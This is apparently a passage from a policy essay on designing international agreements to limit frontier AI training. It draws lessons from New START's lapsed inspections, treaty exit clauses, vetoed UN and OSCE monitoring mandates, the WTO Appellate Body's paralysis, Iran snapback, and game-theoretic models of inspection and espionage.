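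The thirteen-year limit made some sense for a treaty whose main task was to destroy a known stock of weapons. A limit on AI training has no such finishing point, because someone can start a forbidden run on any day that it is in force. The right to inspect should therefore last at least as long as the limit on training.

### New START: how a pause became permanent

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One" inspections at missile, submarine and bomber bases, where inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. This had to be done on site because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. The other eight, "Type Two", covered weapons that were in storage, converted or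 destroyed.

The system was working when inspections stopped. The two countries had used this right almost to the full, making 328 inspections in just over nine years, when the quota for nine full years was 324. Both had also cut their forces to the agreed limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

In March 2020, the United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty because of the coronavirus pandemic, and neither accused the other of wrongdoing. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it by five years. The extension renewed the right to inspect but did not set a date for inspections to resume.

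By the time travel had become easier, Russia had invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 it told Washington that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, under a provision of the treaty's protocol meant for exceptional cases. It complained that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace would stop its own inspectors from reaching the United States, so only the Americans would benefit. That November, while the Biden administration was still trying to revive the talks, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how inspections could take place during a conventional war. Russia called off a meeting on the subject in Cairo later that month.

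On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd to let American inspectors visit such places. The treaty has no suspension clause, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia promised to still keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its data and notifications as a countermeasure, so by mid-2023 each side was relying almost entirely on its satellites and other intelligence.

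Article XIV of New START permitted only one extension, of no more than five years. On 22 September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired. The offer would have preserved the limits but not the inspections. Expiry also ended the duties in Article X not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide weapons from them, which made satellites a weaker substitute for inspections.

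Accounts differ on what followed New START's expiry. That week, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, reported that for the first time since the 1970s there was neither an unwritten understanding nor any negotiations. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was still no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything new (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*).

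The United States wants any new agreement to include China. On 19 October 2026, Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi if they met at the Asia-Pacific summit in China the following month. The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks but insisted that they take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

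New START was in force for fifteen years but had working inspections for only nine. The two governments paused inspections as a sensible health measure, and they never resumed because both sides had to agree on the terms for restarting. By 2022, two and a half years into the pause, Russia did not want to. A better clause would let a pause lapse after, say, ninety days unless both sides renewed it. Russia could still have refused entry, but it would have had to do so openly and take the blame.

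### Why governments want a way out

Negotiators write withdrawal clauses into most treaties, even though these clauses look like a weakness. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016), the first chapter of a book on treaty design, reports that the typical agreement in a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations has a fixed duration and a withdrawal clause. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements in the sample have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

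A government can't know whether an agreement will still suit it in ten years, so the right to leave works as insurance. Without that right, it would protect itself by promising little. Being able to leave reduces its possible loss, so it can risk a deeper commitment, such as opening its most sensitive sites to foreign inspectors.

But easy exit tempts a government to take the benefits of the agreement and leave when it has to meet its own obligations. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined how 86 agreements handle this tension. Besides the notice period, negotiators can set an initial waiting period when nobody may leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both. No party could give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Peacock and colleagues (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*,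 draw on Koremenos and Nau for the idea that long notice discourages free-riding. A government gains less by leaving if the others have a year to react.

Helfer reports that Koremenos later found longer notice periods to be more common where each party is tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods to be more common where a government might not keep its own promise once circumstances or leaders change. A limit on AI training has both problems, because a secret run could bring a large advantage and a new president might want to abandon a predecessor's agreement. There is therefore a case for including both periods.

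Exit rights also protect members that others can outvote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, set this out in a simple model. Let θ be what a weak member gains from belonging to an organisation, and suppose the strong members can push through a policy that takes x away from it. The weak member is left with:

θ − x

A member that is free to leave and get a payoff of zero will stay only while x is no larger than θ. The strong members know this and hold back, so the right to leave has an effect even if nobody uses it. Daßler and colleagues found that, among the organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where each has a veto. They also warn that such clauses may make departures more likely in the long run.

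The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other countries would have to accept decisions they could not block, so on this theory they would demand an exit clause. China might want one too, because a country that expects to be stronger in ten years has little reason to fix today's terms permanently. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010) studies the concessions that states make to reach agreement with a rising power, including withdrawal and sunset clauses.

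Using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, the political scientist Averell Schmidt found that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it.

The research on exit clauses mostly shows what negotiators chose and under what conditions. It makes the insurance theory plausible, but it can't show how many governments would have refused to sign without an exit clause. Studies of trade, fishing or investment treaties also provide little evidence about a case in which the first country to leave might gain a decisive military lead.

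### Finke's plan for ending limits on AI

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will end one day, but few explain how to decide when. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, takes up this question and reviews eight existing agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer. Finke found none that states what must be true for the whole treaty to have done its job. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a party that wants to leave early.

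Finke imagines an agreement to cap training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some weaker AI powers. The parties would raise the cap in steps as the dangers became manageable. Nobody could switch off another country's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke judges each possible condition for raising the cap by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. Preserving sovereignty means that a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risk changes. Precedent means that something similar has worked before. Finke ranks them in that order of importance, except that sovereignty comes ahead of verifiability, and rates the options as follows:

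| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
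| Conditions to be written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's readiness for powerful AI, scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to write a test for it. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it relying on a safeguard that soon failed.

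An absence of incidents is easier to measure but also easier to manipulate, since anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. It is also weak evidence that larger models would be safe, because it covers only models under the cap.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

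Finke's proposal follows the model of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on cuts. In Finke's version, however, the restrictions apply from the first day, and only the conditions for lifting them come later.

The cap is vulnerable to deadlock because an extension requires agreement. A government that wanted the cap to end could reject every set of conditions and wait for the five years to run out. New START ended in much the same way, without either side having to withdraw. Finke suggests that the consent of some signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. That would help if the holdout were a small country, but not much if it were China or the United States.

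### Is four months' notice long enough?

The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke supposes that a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. Four months is fairly short notice, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study.

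This reasoning depends on a high cap, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Scher and colleagues propose a ban with a much lower threshold, which 5,000 H100s could exceed within days. These chips need less than a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt site, and an outsider could install them in an existing building, so construction time would give the signatories hardly any warning.

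Finke also sets the length of the notice period to suit the country that leaves, but the remaining countries have a different interest. If the United States or China leaves, it already has the data centres and could start a forbidden run on the day its notice expires, so the others have only the notice period in which to respond. Four months would let them prepare the chips they have, but probably not build a large new site.

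A treaty could vary the notice period for withdrawal by reason, such as four months if the inspectorate confirmed that an outsider was about to overtake the members and twelve months in all other cases. Governments may resist letting an inspectorate judge their security, perhaps because, as Finke's ranking suggests, parties that feel trapped are more likely to cheat.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence development, is much stricter. It has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing country must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the inspectors' supervision. After it leaves, other countries could still take "Protective Actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

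This closes the gap in Finke's plan, because a country that left the treaty could not keep the means to exploit its departure. But a great power seems unlikely to comply. A government that leaves because it feels threatened will want its chips more than ever, and enforcing the clause would then depend entirely on the threat of force. Some governments might foresee this and refuse to join.

### Permanent or temporary?

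Supporters of a permanent agreement worry most about what happens as an end date approaches. Finke concedes that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last years building data centres and collecting training data, so that they were ready to exceed it as soon as it ended. The date would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a country can prepare for a treaty's end while still bound by it. The treaty barred navies from building battleships over 35,000 tons but did not stop them from planning larger ones. It was to last at least until the end of 1936, with two years' notice required to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its navy had already begun planning the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons, and laid the keel in November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended.

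Defenders of a fixed term can answer that the parties could ban the preparations too, which in an AI agreement would mean limiting new data centres and research as well as training. Finke accepts that this might be necessary but notes that it would make the agreement harder to enforce. Defenders can also point out that a treaty of unlimited duration may still let parties withdraw. The INF Treaty had no end date, and neither did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002 on six months' notice.

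Opponents of a permanent treaty mainly object that it may keep countries from joining, or preserve a body that no longer does anything useful. If researchers found a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, the treaty could keep blocking valuable systems because one member refused to release the others. The usual reply is that the parties can review a permanent treaty every few years, raise the thresholds and redirect the inspectors, without a deadline at which everything lapses. How well this works depends on the amendment rules, because members who benefit from the old limits may block every change.

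The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. Its first term was 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, so no single country could end it by withholding consent. In 1995 the parties made it permanent. Some countries without nuclear weapons have since complained that they gave up their leverage, because the nuclear powers no longer had to earn a renewal by disarming. A deadline can therefore press members to keep their commitments, provided that those who want the agreement to end cannot just wait for it to lapse.

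This seems a better starting point for AI than Finke's five years plus two. A first term would reassure countries that are unsure about joining, and a majority vote at the end would stop one government from letting the agreement lapse. But the majority would have to include the countries with most of the chips, or the renewed agreement would bind only countries with little to inspect.

An agreement can also let inspections continue after it expires or a country withdraws. Helfer notes that many investment treaties have "survival clauses", which protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a party ends the treaty. An AI agreement could require a departing country to keep admitting inspectors for a year or two, so that the others would at least know whether it had begun a large training run. Unlike inspectors, however, investors can take a government to arbitration and try to seize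 its assets abroad if it refuses to pay.

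## How can a member stop an inspection body through its votes?

A government can often stop inspections more easily by staying in a treaty and voting no than by leaving, which requires it to give notice and defend its decision. An inspection body may need its members to consent again before it can extend its mandate, fill vacancies or spend money. If the rules require unanimity or give some members a veto, one refusal can block these decisions. Since 2017 Russia has ended three monitoring bodies by refusing to extend their mandates, and since 2019 the United States has kept the World Trade Organization's appeal court from hearing any cases.

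### Refusing to renew a mandate

A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. If an inspection body's mandate has an end date, the Council must pass a new resolution to keep the body going, so any permanent member can end it by vetoing that resolution.

In August 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and the United States both supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Over the next two years the investigators blamed some attacks on Syria's government, a Russian ally, and others on Islamic State. In October 2017 they were about to report on the sarin attack that had killed dozens of people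 in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, and their mandate was due to expire on 17 November.

Russia asked the Council to wait for the report before voting on an extension. Britain objected that this would tie the investigators' mandate to their findings, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records. The Council voted two days before the report was due, and Russia vetoed the extension. The report then blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun, and three further votes failed:

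| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Extend for one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Extend for one year (American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Extend with changes to the methods (Russian draft) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Extend for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia said it wanted to keep the investigation but correct its flaws. In its draft resolution, it complained that the investigators had not visited the sites of the attacks and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The criticism had some substance. The investigators had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun because of the danger and the time that had passed, and Egypt also wanted site visits. But Russia then rejected Japan's offer of a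 30-day extension to discuss improvements. Its ambassador said Russia could not support a brief technical extension that left the flaws in place, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) reports.

Egypt suggested keeping the decision on whether to continue the investigation separate from any discussion of its reports, and this applies to any inspection body. Otherwise the investigators know that they may lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding. A late renewal can also do damage. Uruguay reminded the Council that after the delayed extension of 2016, the team had needed six months to resume work, and many experienced staff had left.

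With the Security Council deadlocked, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 on 27 June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. The vote was well above the two-thirds majority that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Russia called the decision illegal, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame. The Investigation and Identification Team began work in mid-2019 and has since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. One was a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, when neither the team nor its predecessor was operating.

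The team lacks the Security Council's authority over governments. Syria, then under Bashar al-Assad, refused to let it in, so it had to work from samples, satellite images and witnesses, and it published its finding on Douma almost five years after the attack. After the team's first findings, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 in response, but they could not impose UN sanctions.

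### Why the North Korea sanctions outlived their inspectors

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. From 2009, a panel of eight experts investigated how North Korea evaded them. The Council renewed the panel's mandate every year without a dissenting vote until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed another one-year renewal. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The mandate ran out on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024).

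Russia's ambassador told the Council that the sanctions had lost touch with reality and that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative said Russia cast its veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, 2024). *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) also connects the veto with the war in Ukraine, for which Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles in breach of the sanctions. Russia had good reason to want less scrutiny, though it had also been turning against UN sanctions more generally.

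The panel's supporters had agreed to publish fewer of its reports, some of which had embarrassed Chinese companies, and hoped that China would restrain Russia in return. Russia asked instead for a one-year limit on the sanctions themselves, which the United States refused. The sanctions had no end date, so the Council could lift them only if no permanent member objected. If they had needed yearly renewal, Russia could have ended them by vetoing the renewal.

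The sanctions therefore remain in force without the experts who checked them. When a measure has no end date, one permanent member can keep it in place against the wishes of everyone else, which international lawyers call a "reverse veto". A Council committee still oversees the sanctions, but it works by consensus. Green and colleagues point out that Russia or China could stop its chair from even inviting a speaker.

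In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, in May 2025. This was thirteen months after the closure of the UN panel, which had normally reported twice a year.

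The new team cannot ask governments for information in the Security Council's name, and it consists only of the United States and its allies and close partners. The panel, by contrast, always included a Chinese and a Russian expert. They routinely disputed their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report, but their presence made it harder for their governments to dismiss the panel's findings. Green and colleagues had instead recommended that a body outside the UN be based in a neutral country, with staff from states not allied to the United States. They expected Russia and China to reject even such a body, and companies to rely on it less than on the UN's reports.

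### The monitors in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) takes decisions by consensus, so each of its 57 members in effect has a veto. In 2014 they agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The monitors recorded ceasefire violations and published daily reports. As the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein explained in *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine* (2022), the mission needed a new mandate every year.

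Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and five weeks later refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission there. Its diplomats had long complained that the monitors played down Ukrainian attacks on separatist-held areas. On 31 March the OSCE (2022) attributed the failure to extend the mandate to Russia's position. The mission went into a limited administrative mode, and on 28 April the OSCE (2022) announced that it would close.

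According to Norway's *On the extension of the mandate of the Special Monitoring Mission* (2022), Ukraine, the host, and an overwhelming majority of the members wanted the monitors to stay. Renewing the mandate would not have preserved the monitors' access in spring 2022, because the fighting had already forced the mission to evacuate. But it would have let them resume work wherever conditions improved, without requiring all 57 members to agree again.

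The OSCE has one procedure that works without consensus. Under its Moscow Mechanism, ten members can together send a few independent experts to investigate a human rights crisis in another member state. Forty-five members used it in March 2022, within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to look into war crimes there. The experts produced reports, but a small group working for a few weeks could not replace hundreds of monitors who lived in the country.

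### Leaving the seats empty

Even a body with a permanent mandate can stop working if a member blocks appointments to it. The clearest example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), although it hears trade disputes and does not carry out inspections. It has seven seats with four-year terms, and three of its members must hear each appeal. The WTO's members fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment.

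The United States blocked one reappointment to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017, under presidents of both parties. As terms ended, the number of judges fell from seven to three in 2018 and to one on 11 December 2019. The last judge left in November 2020.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It argues that the judges created rights and obligations that the members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that this cost the country money and that nobody has dealt with its complaints. Blocking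 appointments gave the United States leverage to demand reform, but seven years later the members still haven't agreed on any.

Three-member panels still hear cases at first instance, and governments brought 55 new disputes between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling then never takes effect. Diplomats call this an appeal "into the void", and Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 of them. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States made such an appeal in February 2026, against a ruling on its own tax credits, at the same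 meeting where it blocked the appointments for the 95th time.

In 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, in which participants promise to take appeals to arbitrators. It has 61 participants and has resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general argues that its main value is the participants' promise not to block rulings by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The arrangement binds only those who join, and the United States has not joined.

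### An American watchdog with one member

Dismissing members empties a body faster than blocking their successors does. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether intelligence agencies respect Americans' privacy, and its members can read classified files. It has five seats and needs three members to open an inquiry or finalise its recommendations, according to The Record. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign or be dismissed, and then removed them. One seat was already vacant, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican.

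Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains that the law gives members six-year terms and lets them stay for up to a year afterwards. This helps the board keep working when appointments are slow, but it doesn't stop a president from firing members. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a judge ruled in their favour in May 2025. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that ruling, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, as Hoff's *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (2026) puts it, that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

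The appeals court heard the privacy board case in November. The dismissed members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause from the law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

In October 2024, while it still had enough members, the board adopted rules that let its staff go on publishing reports if it lost its quorum. The staff published one in April 2026, when Williams was still the only member. The report largely praised a programme that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and warned that the FBI might be searching the data for Americans too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed it as the work of one member and not of an independent board, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers,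 raising independence questions* (2026). A rule that keeps an auditor publishing without a quorum may also leave the side that emptied its seats in control of what it publishes. A safer rule would let the staff collect evidence and publish facts but leave any verdict to a full board.

### Withholding the budget or the work programme

A member can leave a body's mandate and people in place but refuse to approve its spending or its work. The OSCE's members must agree unanimously on its budget. After 2021 they failed for years to adopt a new one, and the organisation ran on monthly payments based on the old budget. In late 2019 the United States accepted the WTO's 2020 budget only after the members sharply cut the money for the Appellate Body, which was already about to lose its quorum.

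Members of the OPCW can outvote a government that tries to block its budget. In November 2018 Russia opposed the programme and budget for 2019, which included money for the team that would identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The members approved it by 99 votes to 27. If approval had required unanimity, Russia could have blocked the budget to undo the decision it had failed to stop in June.

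### Snapback, or making the blocker find the votes

Under a reversed default, a measure continues or takes effect unless the members vote to stop it. The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The United States and its European allies wanted to be sure that UN sanctions could return if Iran broke the deal, and they knew that Russia or China might veto a new resolution. Security Council Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, therefore included a procedure known as snapback:

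1. A country that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. A Council member may then propose a resolution to continue the suspension of the sanctions. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it has not adopted the resolution by then, the old sanctions return automatically.

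Because the sanctions return automatically, a veto can help restore them instead of blocking them. Russia and China could normally veto a resolution to impose sanctions, but here they needed a resolution to stop the sanctions from returning, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, starting the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions suspended. Four members voted in favour (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Both proposals had too few votes to pass, so the Western countries did not need their vetoes. Under the ordinary procedure, the Council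 would have had to vote for new sanctions, and Russia would have vetoed them even if nine members had voted in favour.

Russia and China say the sanctions never legally returned. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal by keeping sanctions of their own that they had promised to lift in 2023. They also say the three had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On this view, the three had no right to give notice, and the whole resolution expired as planned on 18 October 2025. The Europeans reply that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, without success, and that they kept their own sanctions because of Iran's breaches.

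The Security Council had a similar dispute in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other members objected, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action. In both 2020 and 2025, the dispute was about who could start the countdown to renewed sanctions. A better clause would name the governments that can give notice, say whether they lose that right by breaking the agreement, and let the countdown continue during legal disputes.

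Snapback worked as its drafters intended but settled much less than they had hoped. It restored the legal ban on certain trade with Iran, but governments still have to enforce the ban, and Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, openly refuse. UN sanctions also depend on a committee and a panel of experts to check for violations. Because such committees work by consensus, Russia and China can obstruct those checks. Iran also still keeps inspectors out of the bombed plants, despite the sanctions.

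The WTO uses the same principle for ordinary disputes. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs. Brazil can ask again on 17 December, and the United States cannot then block the panel alone, according to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026). The members would have to agree unanimously not to create it, and Brazil would be very unlikely to agree. The WTO's founders applied this rule to creating panels and adopting their reports, but not to appointing appeal judges. Those appointments were the only step that still needed American consent, and the United States stopped the system by withholding it.

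### Rules that a single member cannot use

An AI audit body would need protection at every step where it depends on its members, starting with the mandate. The IAEA and the OPCW have permanent mandates, so nobody can end them by withholding a renewal. Frequent renewals are dangerous because the risks add up. If p is the chance that some member blocks any one renewal, the chance of surviving n renewals is:

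(1 − p)^n

If each renewal vote carries a 5 per cent risk of failure, a body has a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty yearly renewals and an 81 per cent chance of surviving four renewals at five-year intervals. In practice the risk rises when inspectors find something, as in Syria and North Korea, so a government that plans to break the rules has a reason to do so shortly before a renewal. If governments insist on a regular review, the mandate can continue automatically unless, say, two-thirds of them vote to end it.

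The statute of the International Court of Justice guards against blocked appointments by keeping judges in office until their places are filled. The same rule would have kept the WTO's Appellate Body running. The Appellate Body had a rule that let departing judges finish their cases, but the judges had written that rule themselves. The United States attacked it because the members had never agreed to it, which is why such a rule belongs in the founding treaty.

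If the chief inspector stays in office until a successor is appointed, a government that likes the incumbent can keep that person there indefinitely by blocking every successor. It helps to set a time limit, after which the members choose a successor by majority vote from a list of candidates. The treaty also has to restrict dismissals. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when the president removed three of its members.

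The simplest protection against a blocked budget is to let last year's continue. If the European Union starts a year without a budget, it can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. A frozen budget keeps the inspectors at work, but at 3 per cent inflation it loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, and it contains no money for new tasks. This would affect an AI auditor sooner than most inspection bodies, because the data centres it inspects keep growing.

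### Would a great power join a body it cannot block?

One objection is that the governments that matter most would never accept such rules. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to join the UN without a veto in the Security Council. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor can open cases without the Council's permission.

The OPCW is the best evidence against this objection. All three countries belong to it, none has a veto, and its inspectors have worked at American and Russian chemical weapons sites. Russia lost the votes on identifying attackers and on the budget, and in 2023 it failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, yet it remained a member. The IAEA's board also decides by vote, but that is weaker evidence because the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose.

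Even the OPCW's experience may not carry over to AI. The great powers accepted its rules when they no longer valued chemical weapons much, but the United States and China both see advanced AI as central to their future strength. Snapback passed unanimously in 2015 partly because it threatened Iran but none of the countries voting on it.

A compromise would let the United States and China each veto an expansion of the body (new inspection powers, lower compute thresholds or a larger budget) but not the continuation of its existing mandate, staff or funding. Each would then know, when it signed, the most it could ever have to accept. However, either could stop the body from adapting, which is a serious problem in a field that changes as fast as AI.

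Whether inspections continue or stop by default matters most in a very small body, such as the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which starts with two members. If both governments must agree to continue inspections, either can end them. If inspections continue until both agree to stop, a government that alone wants them to end has to withdraw from the agreement or openly turn the inspectors away.

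## Why does fear of spying lead countries to refuse inspection?

Governments that turn inspectors away often accuse them of spying, and in Iraq in the 1990s the accusation was partly true. Inspectors have to look closely at a country's factories, bases or data centres to check whether it is keeping an agreement, and they may also see things that would help an enemy. A government can therefore have a good reason to keep them out even if it is hiding nothing forbidden.

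### When an agreement is possible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the problem with a model of two states. One, the inspected state, could secretly build up its arms. Its rival could respond with sanctions, an attack or its own arms build-up. All of this is expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which the inspected state does not arm and the rival makes concessions in return. The inspected state decides whether to admit monitors. If it refuses, the rival has to rely on spies and satellites.

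Coe and Vaynman assume, for simplicity, that an attempt to arm has a cost and a fixed chance of success in each period. They also assume that the rival may miss a secret attempt but never detects one that isn't happening. Monitoring costs no money in their model, and anything it reveals beyond whether the inspected state is complying can help only the rival in a conflict.

Under what they call the transparency requirement, monitors must catch cheating often enough that it does not pay. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is:

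[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which a cheat loses when the rival finds out. G is how much more the cheat gains by arming successfully than by being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitors then have to detect at least 44 per cent of attempts if G is 60, and at least 89 per cent if G is 100.

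The inspected state's need for security limits how much monitoring a deal can include. The deal has to offer each side more than it could get by breaking it. The rival could break it by attacking with the help of what its inspectors have learned, and the inspected state could break it by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. As inspectors learn more, an attack becomes more attractive to the rival, until no division of the benefits can satisfy both sides. If that happens at 60 per cent detection, and deterring cheating takes 89 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both governments would prefer one to an arms race.

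If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states in Coe and Vaynman's model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that monitors with enough access can detect any attempt to cheat. That assumption would fail for AI chips at a site nobody knows about. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China could.

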